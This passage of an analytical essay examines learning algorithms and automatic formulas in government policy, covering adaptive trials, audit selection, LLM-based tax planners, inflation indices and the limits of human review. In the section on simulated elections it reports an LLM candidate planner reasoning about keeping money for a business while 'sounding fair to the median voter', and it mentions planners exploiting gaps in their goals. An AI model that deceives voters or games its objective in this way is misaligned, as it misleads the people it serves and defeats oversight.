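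Even with the simpler method, some officials at first thought it wasteful to test travellers from countries that seemed safe. The designers added charts to the officials' dashboards showing how uncertain the estimates for those countries were, which helped explain the tests. Exploration is the part of a learning system most likely to look like a mistake, so people who can stop the system especially need to understand it.

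### Job assistance in Jordan

A real trial in Jordan closely resembles the employment office example. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, ran it in 2019 with 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians who wanted work. *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* (Quinn, Caria and colleagues, 2020) describes the four options. Participants could receive 65 dinars (about $92) in cash, information about interviews and workers' rights, or a planning calendar with reminders to keep looking for work. A control group received only a leaflet and 4 dinars, which everyone got.

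The researchers divided people into 16 groups by nationality, gender, schooling and work experience, because different options might suit different groups. They also modified Thompson sampling so that no option would disappear:

chance of an option = 0.2 × ¼ + 0.8 × probability that it is the best option for the group

If there is a 70 percent probability that cash is the best option for a group, a new member of the group has a 61 percent chance of getting it. Even an option that looks hopeless has a 5 percent chance of being assigned, because a fraction of assignments, set at 0.2, is spread evenly across the options. Raising that fraction produces more accurate knowledge for helping people later but does less for the people in the trial. Quinn and colleagues prove that this trade-off exists, but the proof cannot determine the right number. They chose it before the trial, along with the options,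 the groups and the measure of success. The software then assigned each person, and nobody had to approve changes in the share of people given each option.

The researchers measured success by whether a participant had paid work six weeks later, which they checked with a short phone call. By that measure, none of the options made a noticeable difference on average. The researchers estimated that giving each group its best option would raise employment by about 1 percentage point, which amounts to a 20 percent increase because so few participants had jobs.

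Later surveys, however, showed that after four months cash had raised employment among the Syrians by 3.8 percentage points, or about 70 percent, and their earnings by 65 percent. The Jordanians' employment and earnings did not improve. The trial's most important result was therefore in data that the software never used, and the researchers found it because they had planned longer surveys and kept every option in use. An agency that looked only at the six-week figures would have had little reason to spend more on cash.

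Using the four-month result from the start would also have had a drawback. People joined the trial over about ten months, and the software would have had nothing to learn from for the first four months. Learning systems work best with quick results, but many of the results that governments care about take a long time to appear.

*An adaptive targeted field experiment* (Caria, Gordon and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, reports the same 20 percent gain from targeting. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, object that the original method assumed a single best way of assigning the options. If no option helps a certain group, they are all equally good for that group, and the one with the best results may have come first by chance. Whitehouse and colleagues instead choose a policy using data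 from earlier participants and test it on later ones. Their estimates are generally more conservative, but they confirm that targeting helped the Syrians.

Their paper also explains why learning systems are hard to evaluate afterwards. As such a system gets better at avoiding poor options, it collects less data about them. Someone who later wants to check whether the system was right to abandon an option has few cases to examine.

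### Choosing whom to audit

Much of the practical experience with bandit algorithms comes from businesses, especially online advertising, where software learns which adverts people click on. Henderson and colleagues use the term "advertisement fallacy" for applying the same methods to government without changing them. Their main example, selecting US tax returns for audit, is a research problem. They describe how a bandit algorithm could select the returns, but do not report that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has handed the selection over to one.

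The IRS audits roughly 0.5 to 1.1 percent of individual returns each year. In the bandit version, software picks a batch of returns and auditors find out how much tax each person owed. The reward is the difference between the tax owed and the tax reported. The policy parameter is the share of audits that goes to each kind of return.

The IRS has to estimate how much tax people underpay in total, including people it has no reason to suspect, whereas an advertiser can drop an unpopular advert without knowing exactly how unpopular it was. Suppose 1,000 high-risk taxpayers underpay by $5,000 each on average and 9,000 others by $200, so the true average across all 10,000 is $680. An agency with 100 audits would collect the most by using them all on the high-risk group, which would bring in $500,000 but provide no information about the other 9,000 people. Moving 20 of those audits to the other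 group would let the agency estimate the overall average, but would reduce revenue by $96,000, to $404,000.

Henderson and colleagues suggest two ways of putting this into the objective function. Software could minimise lost revenue plus a weight times the error in the estimate, or it could maximise revenue while keeping the error below a limit. A person has to choose the weight or the limit. A limit fits better with legal duties, which often take that form. For example, federal guidance from 2018 recommended that agencies produce unbiased estimates of improper payments, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points or less.

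The law may also require agencies to have good reasons for their decisions. US courts can strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", and on one reading this rules out decisions based on correlations that happen to predict well. Researchers once trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Those patients did die less often, because doctors had treated them quickly and thoroughly. A system that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk. Advertisers don't face this problem when they learn from clicks, since they have no duty to explain why one person saw an advert.

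Results also arrive much more slowly in government. In Brazil, a federal agency audits local governments for corruption, and researchers found that using software to choose whom to audit could catch nearly twice as much of it as choosing at random. But an audit can take years, and the agency has to choose a whole year's audits at once. By the time results arrive, the officials may have left and the law may have changed. A learning system may also keep sending inspectors to the same places because it has data on them.

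Still, these are not arguments for keeping current practice, since agencies that rely on inspectors' intuition also trade off revenue against knowledge. Henderson and colleagues, like Mökander and Schroeder, see a benefit in writing such trade-offs down. They add that deliberate exploration would give an agency evidence about whether its policy works, and they recommend introducing learning systems gradually, with continuous oversight.

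### When the taxpayers learn too

A bandit algorithm in its basic form looks at the immediate result of each choice. Reinforcement learning in the fuller sense also takes account of how a choice changes the situation for later ones. Its usual objective is to maximise

reward now + γ × reward next year + γ² × reward the year after + …

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Suppose a city can repair a bridge for $2 million this year or for $5 million next year. Software that counted only this year's spending would wait. With a γ of 0.9, next year's bill counts as $4.5 million, so the software repairs the bridge now. With a γ below 0.4 it would wait again. Choosing γ is partly a decision about how much today's taxpayers should do for those who come later.

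Taxes are a harder case than bridges because taxpayers change their behaviour in response. Emmanuel Saez's standard formula for setting income tax rates depends on how strongly people's incomes react to tax, but that reaction can change when the rates do. Researchers have tried to deal with this by simulating an economy in which workers learn how much to work under the current tax, and a planner learns which taxes produce the best results once the workers have adapted. The AI Economist, which Salesforce researchers introduced in 2020, used reinforcement learning for both the workers and the planner.

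More recent versions use large language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers, each with a written biography and an earning ability based on US census data. One biography describes a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that high taxes punish success. The workers choose their hours, and the planner changes the rates in seven tax brackets by at most 20 percentage points at a time. The planner tries to maximize the sum of the workers' wellbeing, with more weight for those who earn less.

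The planner scored higher when it changed taxes less often. With 16 simulation steps between changes, it reached about 65 percent of the best possible score, because workers were still adjusting to the last change. With 128 steps, it reached 90 percent. Real workers may take years to change jobs or retrain, so a system that adjusted taxes every month would learn mostly from reactions that had barely begun.

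The planner's instructions were in ordinary English and included advice to try different rates and keep the ones that worked. Without the advice to keep good rates, the score fell from 84.9 to 63.0 percent of the best possible. A few words in a prompt therefore had a large effect on the tax system, though a legislator would hardly recognize them as tax policy.

Under the planner's tax rates, workers with the written biographies had a welfare score 93 percent higher than under actual US rates. The researchers then searched for better rates close to the planner's solution and got a gain of 114 percent. In a simpler test with three brackets, Saez's formula also beat the language model. The researchers report an improvement on Saez in the paper's summary, but in these comparisons the planner approached Saez's results without matching them.

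### Elected planners

Karten and colleagues also let the simulated workers elect their planner. At the end of each tax year, candidates published platforms and the workers voted. One candidate wanted to keep more money for a business and reasoned about how to do this while "sounding fair to the median voter".

With three workers, two of them kept electing each other. They kept their own wellbeing at around 8,000 on the simulation's scale, while the third was about 25 percent worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and each new planner reset the taxes. Welfare jumped when a planner found an unusually good tax schedule and drifted when a bad planner won.

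The researchers think that this turnover could do better than a fixed optimal tax when people want different things. Elections would work a bit like exploration in a bandit algorithm, since each new planner tries policies that the old one would not have considered. This is an interesting argument against leaving a learning system undisturbed once it has a good goal. But the simulation is weak evidence about real elections, because language models played both the candidates and the voters, and no one had to live under the taxes. Changing the whole tax system every year would also make it hard for real people to decide whether to buy a house or start a firm.

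### What a simulated gain is worth

*TaxAgent* reports even more favourable results for a language model, in a simulation of 50 households over 120 months. The paper measures success by multiplying equality by average wealth, so a society with an equality score of 0.60 and an average wealth of 100 scores the same as one with 0.75 and 80. For the first 40 months the model did no better than US taxes or Saez's formula, but later it did better than both. It kept unemployment between 2 and 5 percent. Inflation, which was not part of the score, was about 8 percent. The paper describes this as healthy compared with the swings in the version without taxes, but few central banks would consider that rate healthy, and Saez's formula kept inflation lower.

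These simulated gains don't show that a real economy would benefit. In *LLM Economist*, workers' skills never change and people adjust their hours without delay. A real taxpayer can hire an accountant, move abroad or work for cash. If the simulation leaves out these options, the planner may arrive at high taxes that look harmless only because nobody in the simulation can avoid them. The comparison between tax systems then partly measures how well each one suits the simulation.

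A simulation of Covid-19 policy illustrates the problem. In *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning system on data from 186 countries. It chose among three levels of lockdown and three levels of travel restriction, and its score combined falls in infections and deaths with rises in recoveries. After 100 simulated weeks it scored about 12.5 percent, against 9.5 percent for real governments. It suspended flights in 98 percent of its decisions, with or without limits on gatherings, though the researchers describe its choices as balanced and moderate. The score did not count the harm done by suspending flights, so nothing offset even a small health benefit. The researchers acknowledge that governments used many other measures and faced economic, social and political constraints that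 the model left out.

Better simulations would help, but researchers would still need to know when a system had gone wrong. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) warns that these algorithms depend on accurate simulators and are sensitive to small choices in their setup. They can also settle on a poor policy without any sign that a better one exists. An official might see stable taxes and a steady score and reasonably conclude that such a system was working.

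Simulations are more useful for finding flaws than for proving benefits. If a planner exploits a gap in its goal in a simulation of 100 workers, legislators have a good reason not to give the same goal to a real tax authority. Good simulated results give them a proposal that still needs testing.

### What governments have announced

The United Arab Emirates has announced one of the most ambitious government programmes of this kind. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services. The system is meant to track how laws affect people and the economy, and to suggest amendments. The government said this could make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. In June 2025 it said an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026.

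This resembles a learning system because information about a law's effects leads to a proposed new version, but the announced design does not include automatic updates. Under the country's constitution, the cabinet prepares federal bills, the Federal National Council discusses them, the Supreme Council of the emirates' rulers ratifies them, and the president signs them. People still have to enact each change, just as the prime minister's office had to authorise each grey-listing in Greece.

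How fast a system makes proposals could matter as much as whether an official has to sign them. Eva put forward a handful of countries over a summer, so officials had time to discuss each one. A system that reviewed every federal law could produce far more proposals. Ministers would then have to choose which to examine closely, and if they used the system to rank the proposals, it would also influence which parts of the law ministers thought about.

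## The measurements that drive the updates

An update rule uses only the figures it receives, so whoever chooses or produces those figures can change a policy without changing the rule. Even small differences in the figures add up over time. Suppose a pension of $1,000 a month is tied to a price index for 20 years. If the index rises by 2.5 percent a year, the pension reaches $1,639. If officials use an index that rises by 2.25 percent a year, the pension reaches $1,561, which is about 5 percent less, without anyone having voted for a cut.

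### Which prices, and whose

The chained CPI, a newer index, has in fact grown about 0.25 percentage points more slowly each year than the traditional indices, according to CBO's *Use an Alternative Measure of Inflation to Index Social Security*, a policy option from the US Congress's budget office. It accounts more fully for substitution, such as buying more pears when apples become expensive. Congress already uses it for income tax brackets, where a slower index raises more tax, but not for Social Security. Extending it to benefits would have reduced the deficit by $256.5 billion between 2023 and 2032. The Social Security Administration's *Summary Measures and Graphs*, based on its 2026 forecasts, estimates that a chained index would close 15 percent of the pension programme's long-term shortfall.

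Many economists consider the chained index more accurate, but it measures the spending of all urban consumers. Social Security currently uses an index that covers urban wage earners and clerical workers, who by definition have jobs, unlike most beneficiaries. The Congressional Research Service's *Alternative Inflation Measures for the Social Security Cost-of-Living Adjustment (COLA)* compares both with an experimental index for people aged 62 and over, which rises about 0.2 percentage points a year faster than the current index, largely because older people spend more on health care.

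By age 85, a retiree would get 6.5 percent less under the chained index than under current law, and 4.6 percent more under the index for older people. The pension under the index for older people would be nearly 12 percent larger than under the chained index, although each keeps up with inflation as measured by a respectable index. The index for older people has flaws too, since it uses prices from the same shops as the ordinary index and changes only how much each item counts.

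A slower-growing index would reduce pensions most at the ages when people depend on them most. Social Security provides at least 80 percent of income for 54 percent of recipients aged 80 and over, compared with 29 percent of those aged 65 to 69. But people with higher earnings tend to live longer, so they would lose more over a lifetime. A member of Congress who proposed cutting the pensions of 85-year-olds by 6.5 percent would have to defend these effects, while one who proposes a more accurate index can discuss how to measure prices instead.

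### Britain changes its index

British ministers changed the index used to raise benefits, tax credits and public service pensions. In June 2010, HM Treasury's *Budget 2010* (2010) announced that these would rise with the consumer prices index (CPI) instead of the retail prices index (RPI) from April 2011. The Treasury expected to save £5.84 billion a year by 2014-15. *Shrinking Support* (Whittaker, 2012) gives a projected saving of £10.6 billion for 2015-16. The first increase under the CPI was 3.1 percent, compared with 4.6 percent under the RPI.

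Trade unions took the government to court over the switch from the RPI to the CPI. The High Court judgment cites an estimate that the switch could eventually reduce pension scheme members' benefits by as much as 15 percent on average. It also explains that the RPI leaves out the richest 4 percent of households and the fifth of pensioner households that live mainly on state benefits. The CPI includes these households but leaves out council tax, which many pensioners pay, and mortgage interest, which few pay.

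Most of the gap between the RPI and the CPI comes from the way statisticians average price changes. Suppose one kind of bread roll goes from £1 to £1.50 while another stays at £1. For many goods, the RPI uses the arithmetic mean of the two changes, which is 25 percent. The CPI mostly uses the geometric mean, the square root of 1.5 × 1, which gives 22.5 percent. If the first roll goes back to £1 the next year, the arithmetic method gives a fall of 16.7 percent. Both rolls then cost what they did at the start, but the arithmetic method records inflation of 4.2 percent over the two years, while the geometric method records none.

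Ministers had respectable reasons for preferring the CPI. In 2009 lower mortgage rates had pushed RPI inflation below zero, although only 7 percent of pensioners had a mortgage. But the High Court found that the immediate reason for the switch to the CPI was the need to cut welfare spending. The unions argued that the minister should first have worked out which index was best and considered the savings only if the indices were equally good.

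Two of the three judges disagreed. They held that measuring inflation involves many expert judgments, with "no single or simple right answer", and that a minister may choose the cheaper of two fair methods. The third, Mr Justice McCombe, thought the law required the minister to check whether benefits had kept their value. The obligation, he wrote, "is not to find a method that will produce savings" (quoted by Out-Law News). The Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed the unions' appeal in *FDA, Prospect & others v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2012), adding that ministers would have chosen the CPI even without the savings.

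The majority's view of statistics is sound, but it lets a minister save billions a year while still keeping the promise to protect pensions from inflation. The decision was at least public, and both houses of Parliament debated it. But the change also applied automatically to about 12 million members of public service pension schemes, because an older law tied their pensions to state benefits.

A House of Lords committee later warned about "index-shopping" and called for a single measure of inflation, according to UK Parliament's *Fix RPI or risk breaching statutory duty*. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the journalist Chris Giles had told the committee that governments tend to use the lower CPI when they pay people and the higher RPI when they collect money, for example on student loans.

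### Argentina's false figures

While British ministers chose between two honestly compiled indices, Argentina's government interfered with the index itself between 2007 and 2015. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) describes how the government tried to identify the shops whose prices statisticians were sampling, then took control of the statistics office. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from retailers' websites and found that they rose by 20.1 percent a year between 2007 and 2011, while official inflation was 8.5 percent. At those rates, a payment linked to the official index loses a third of its purchasing power in four years. Argentina had sold bonds linked to that index, so low figures reduced what it owed.

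The IMF (2013) censured Argentina for making too little progress in correcting its price and output data. By then outsiders had known about the problem for years. Shoppers could see prices rising, and surveys by Di Tella University found that people perceived much higher inflation than the official rate. Cavallo's method gave results much closer to official figures in Brazil and Chile, so its use of online prices was unlikely to explain the discrepancy in Argentina. But a formula that used only the official index would have included no other data to check it against.

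### When drivers learn the toll formula

A system can also go wrong when its figures are accurate. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that governments cannot safely predict the effects of a new policy from past behaviour, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy. The usual example of this argument, known as the Lucas critique, is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment in the 1960s. Once workers and firms came to expect higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the extra inflation no longer reduced unemployment.

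In a smaller example, the transport researchers Michael Janson and David Levinson changed the prices on Minnesota toll lanes where tolls rise automatically with traffic, and found that more drivers entered when the toll went up. This was probably because drivers had learned how the toll worked and took a high price as a sign of a traffic jam in the free lanes. Drivers on a road with a fixed toll could not have learned anything about traffic from an increase, so engineers using data from such a road would have expected fewer drivers to enter.

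A mistake like this can make a toll formula slow the lane it is meant to speed up. If the formula adds $0.10 for every km/h below the target speed, and each extra dollar slows the lane by 1 km/h, the shortfall grows by a tenth at every update, from 8 km/h to 8.8 and then 9.7, until the toll reaches its cap. Drivers would presumably start to leave at some price, but the cap might be lower than that. The speed sensors would be working perfectly throughout. An engineer could discover the problem by deliberately varying the toll, as Janson and Levinson did, but someone who only watched the speeds would probably blame heavy traffic.

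### When the measure becomes the target

In other cases the measure becomes less reliable. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control, an observation known as Goodhart's law. The American psychologist Donald Campbell similarly warned, in what is now called Campbell's law, that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Argentina fits Campbell's version closely, because the government had a financial reason to lower an index that determined its own payments.

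Medicare pays private insurers a monthly amount for each member, and more for members with more recorded illnesses. Recorded illnesses are a reasonable guide to someone's medical costs when nobody gains from recording more of them. But this payment rule gave insurers a reason to search their members' medical histories for every diagnosis they could add. Members of private plans are now recorded as sicker than similar patients in the government's own plan.

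In response, Congress required officials to reduce the payments by at least 5.9 percent. Officials have kept to that minimum, although Congress's advisers on Medicare have repeatedly estimated that the extra diagnoses raise payments by more than that. The reduction is also the same for every insurer, whether or not it pads its records. One patient's file may show nothing wrong, since each diagnosis can be genuine. Researchers can see the inflation by comparing large groups of similar patients under the two kinds of plan.

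### When results arrive late

The chained CPI is also slow to become final. Statisticians publish a first figure within weeks, but it relies on estimates of what people bought. According to the Congressional Research Service, the final figure can take up to two years, but Social Security has to announce its annual increase in October. Some proposals would use the first figure and correct any error in later years, which would work for most pensioners but not for those who died before the correction.

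It seems sensible to wait for reliable results before changing a policy. *Allostatic Control Systems* (Nguy, 2026) tested this idea in an abstract computer simulation of systems that adjust their own reference value, meaning the target or threshold they work to. Restaurant inspections make the test easier to follow. Suppose each restaurant has a risk score between 0 and 1, and the office inspects those at or above a threshold. An unnecessary inspection adds 1 penalty point and a missed problem adds 2.

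Each run of the simulation had 4,000 such decisions. The share of cases that needed action was 35 percent for the first 1,000, then 15, then 65, then 35 again. The best threshold therefore moved from about 0.50 to 0.55, 0.44 and back to 0.50. For only three-quarters of cases, the system learned whether its decision had been right, on average about 50 decisions later. After every 50 decisions, it could move the threshold by up to 0.01.

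Nguy compared two versions that used the same formula to move the threshold. One used the latest results available. The other put cases into batches of 50 and waited until it had results for at least 70 percent of a batch. It started with the oldest complete batch, used each batch only once and discarded any that had become too old.

Over 100 runs, the version that waited had costs 1.51 percent higher than the version with the latest results. It did worse in 71 runs, better in 24 and equally well in 5. When the share of cases needing action fell to 15 percent, the version that waited failed to get close to the new best threshold within 1,000 decisions in 94 runs, and the version with the latest results failed in 81. A system that never moved its threshold did about as well as the version with the latest results, and better than the one that waited.

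Learning could have helped in principle. A system that knew about each change immediately, and moved its threshold in the same small steps, would have cut costs by about 5 percent compared with the version that used the latest results. With a lag of 100 decisions, the gain would have been 1.6 percent, and with a lag of 150 it would have disappeared. Nguy suggests a rough test: evidence must mature before the conditions it describes have passed. Meeting that test is not enough, because the correction also takes time to have an effect.

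The experiment does not prove that waiting is always a mistake, because the slower version combined several rules, and starting with the oldest batch may have caused much of the damage. Acting early is also risky. In the Jordanian job trial, the benefit of cash appeared after four months but not after six weeks. In another of Nguy's tests, the scores contained no information, but both versions moved their thresholds anyway and would have appeared to be learning to an official watching them.

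### Policies that change what people want

In all these cases, people could in principle compare a policy's results with what they wanted from it. That becomes harder if the policy also changes what they want. In their thought experiment about a self-adjusting tax system, Mökander and Schroeder argue that even if people choose the ends, a system that shapes citizens' behaviour and preferences also "de facto" shapes those ends. The public would then judge the tax system by values that the system had helped shape.

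Their evidence comes mainly from research by Sven Steinmo and John D'Attoma, who found that people trust institutions and obey laws more where rules are clear, coherent and consistently applied. Swedes have few special deductions and can find out what others pay, while Americans face much more paperwork and suspect that everyone else has a better deal. The comparison supports a link between tax systems and attitudes, but it is hard to tell which comes first, because people who already trust each other may find it easier to agree on simple taxes.

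Mökander and Schroeder infer that automation could make people more willing to pay taxes by removing arbitrary exemptions. Their system might instead make people less willing, because its experiments on taxpayers would give them good reason to suspect that others were getting a better deal.

German reunification offers stronger evidence that governments shape preferences, because the post-war border had divided people with a largely shared history. The economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that after reunification, people from the formerly communist East were considerably more likely than those from the West to want the state to provide for them. They estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear.

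Attitudes can also change much faster. Shortly before Stockholm began a trial of congestion charges in 2006, only about a third of residents supported them. Traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth, and within a few years around two-thirds of residents supported the charges. But the US welfare reform of 1996, which introduced time limits and work requirements, seems to have had little effect on public opinion. Some of its supporters had hoped voters would become more generous towards poor people once recipients had to work. The political scientists Joe Soss and Sanford Schram found no such change, and suggested that policies influence opinion less when most people have no direct experience of them.

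So Mökander and Schroeder's claim is plausible for taxes, which nearly everyone pays, but it is too general. A system that made many small changes might go unnoticed and leave attitudes unchanged. None of this research concerns a system designed to change people's preferences, and a learning system could change them without anyone intending it. Suppose a city's software chooses tolls to maximise public approval. Toll A has 35 percent approval in its first year and 65 percent in each year after that, while toll B has a steady 50 percent. If the software counts only the first year, it picks B, but if it adds up approval over five years, it picks A, by 295 points to 250.

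Toll A may well be the better policy if people came to like it because their journeys were quicker, but it is harder to defend if they just gave up objecting. The approval figures are the same in both cases, so researchers would have to ask people for their reasons. But a survey could not establish what people would have wanted if the toll had never existed. Researchers could learn something from a similar city without a toll, but a national tax leaves no untaxed group for comparison.

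### What an observer could notice

Some measurement errors are easy to see. In 2010 British statisticians made what they thought was a routine change to how they collected clothing prices. A peer told the House of Lords, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2019), that the price of women's clothing in the RPI had fallen by 2.5 percent a year between 1987 and 2009. From 2010 to 2017, it apparently rose by 11.1 percent a year. Anyone who bought clothes could have seen that this was wrong, and the gap between the RPI and the CPI was a second warning to statisticians.

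The statistics authority admitted the error but did not correct it. The error added about 0.3 points a year to the RPI, which raised rail fares and student loan interest. Wired-Gov's *Retail Price Index must be fixed, says Lords Committee* (2019) reports that holders of inflation-linked government bonds received around £1 billion a year in extra interest. A correction needed the chancellor's consent, which the authority did not request because it expected a refusal. The Treasury said it could not act without a request.

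OBR's *How a change to the RPI would affect our fiscal forecasts* points to the likely losses for bondholders as a reason for leaving the RPI alone. A lower RPI would have saved the government money, so its own finances do not explain this. Statisticians are now due to bring the RPI into line with a version of the CPI in 2030, twenty years after the change to clothing prices.

Other errors don't produce a strange figure that someone might notice. The RPI's household spending data leave out the poorest pensioners, so nobody can tell from the data whether those pensioners' costs are rising faster than average. Someone has to notice the omission and then collect figures on these pensioners separately.

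A learning system can also create such gaps. In Nguy's simulation, results arrived whether or not the system had acted, but a real food-safety office finds out about a dirty kitchen mainly by inspecting it. If its software raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, inspectors stop visiting restaurants that score 0.55. All the office's new results then come from restaurants above 0.6, so the office cannot tell from them that the threshold is too high. The proportion of inspections that find a problem may even go up, which looks like success. A few random visits below the threshold would expose the mistake, but they could seem wasteful, like Greece's tests of travellers from apparently safe countries.

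## Human review of individual updates

The most common proposal for keeping people in control is that someone should approve each update, or at least watch the updates and stop the bad ones. Suppose a road authority resets the toll on each of ten stretches of toll lane every six minutes, which makes 2,400 updates a day. If a person spends two minutes checking each one, a single day's updates take 80 hours to check.

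The authority could probably afford this. Reviewing the ten updates made every six minutes would take 20 minutes of work, so four people would have to be on duty around the clock. At $30 an hour each, they would cost $2,880 a day, or about 3 cents per driver for 100,000 drivers. One person working alone would have 36 seconds for each update.

Even with enough reviewers, the checks would not be reliable. Suppose one update in 1,000 is faulty, and the reviewers catch 90 percent of the faulty ones and wrongly reject 2 percent of the rest. On a typical day they would stop two faulty tolls and 48 sound ones. That may still be worthwhile if a faulty toll does far more harm than a needless rejection. But a reviewer who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9 percent of the time, which makes it easy to stop looking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes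 approving each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions.

Besides time, a reviewer needs to understand an update well enough to judge it, have some incentive to object if it looks wrong, and know what to do instead. With a fixed toll formula, understanding the update is easy but not very useful, because the computer will have done the calculation correctly. Any doubts she has will probably be about the target speed or the cap, which she has no power to change. With a learning system, she may not be able to check even the calculation.

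### Watching a system that usually works

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains why skill is a problem too. It describes industrial plants and aircraft where designers automated the work because they thought human operators were unreliable, then left those operators the tasks the designers could not automate. In practice, the operators had to watch the system and take over when it failed.

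Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target, as a toll formula does when its step size is too large. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have lost this skill. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who responds to a toll alarm at 5:10 p.m. has no such preparation.

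Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens, according to research Bainbridge cites. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator also cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules, since it works faster and takes more into account than she can. She can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the authority bought the software because people could not set good tolls every six minutes, she may have no sound basis for that judgment either, leaving her with what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

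Automatic control can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Suppose more drivers want to use a toll lane each month. The formula raises the toll, and traffic stays at 50 km/h until the toll reaches its cap, when the lane suddenly slows. An operator watching the speed would see nothing unusual until then, although the toll had been rising for months.

Bainbridge's paper is a short essay that draws on other people's studies. Some of its warnings are less urgent for tolls than for aircraft, because a road authority can freeze a toll for ten minutes without endangering anyone. The loss of skill may matter more over a longer period. Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. After 20 years of automatic tolls, an authority might employ nobody who had ever set one.

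### What oversight policies ask for

Many governments require human oversight of algorithms, some of them by law. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts from around the world and objected to all three approaches he found.

| What the policy asks for | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
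| Limits on decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | An agency can comply by adding a token reviewer |
| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in harmful ways |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients have not helped much |

Meaningful input usually means that people have the power to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider other relevant information. Green cites evidence against relying on each of these conditions. US judges can overrule risk scores, and often do so to detain people whose scores favored release. Explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong. Training reduces the tendency to defer to machines but does not eliminate it. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they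 actually were.

Green also thinks the policies contradict themselves. Some guidance warns that decisions count as automated if reviewers nearly always agree with the algorithm. But he argues that if an algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. The same difficulty affects research. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares six systems and uses how often reviewers reject recommendations to judge whether oversight is nominal. A low rejection rate could mean that the staff are not paying attention or that the software is good. On the toll road in the example, the right number of rejections is two or three a day, so an operator under pressure to show her independence would have to reject sound tolls.

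### Do people defer to machines?

Green's conclusion depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those told that it came from a human expert. A second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result.

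The second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the study with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made civil servants more alert to the danger.

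These experiments are evidence against the idea that people abandon their own judgment whenever a machine is involved. They do not prove that people check algorithms well enough, since participants might have trusted both the algorithm and the expert too much. *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, also suggests that people keep using their own judgment. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Reviewers like these might catch some of a system's mistakes, but they would be least likely to catch mistakes they would make themselves.

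The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Software there gives staff a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate, and for a time it displayed some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could judge the score against other information they had about each family. Green mentions this study as an exception, though it is one of the few studies of real officials dealing with real errors.

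More recent work is also mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that participants in one laboratory study changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, but that several newer studies found frequent overrides. In research on 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they were good at picking out useful information it did not have. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

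Reviewers may also run out of chances to intervene. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) uses records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers can depart from the usual assignment, for example by moving a household from an emergency shelter to transitional housing. The researchers inferred the usual rule from the records, so this is not a study of people reviewing software. Caseworkers made more exceptions in favour of a programme when places in it had just opened, so the number of exceptions depended on available places as well as on how well the rule suited each family. Using a place for one household also leaves one fewer for the next.

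### What reviewers have to lose

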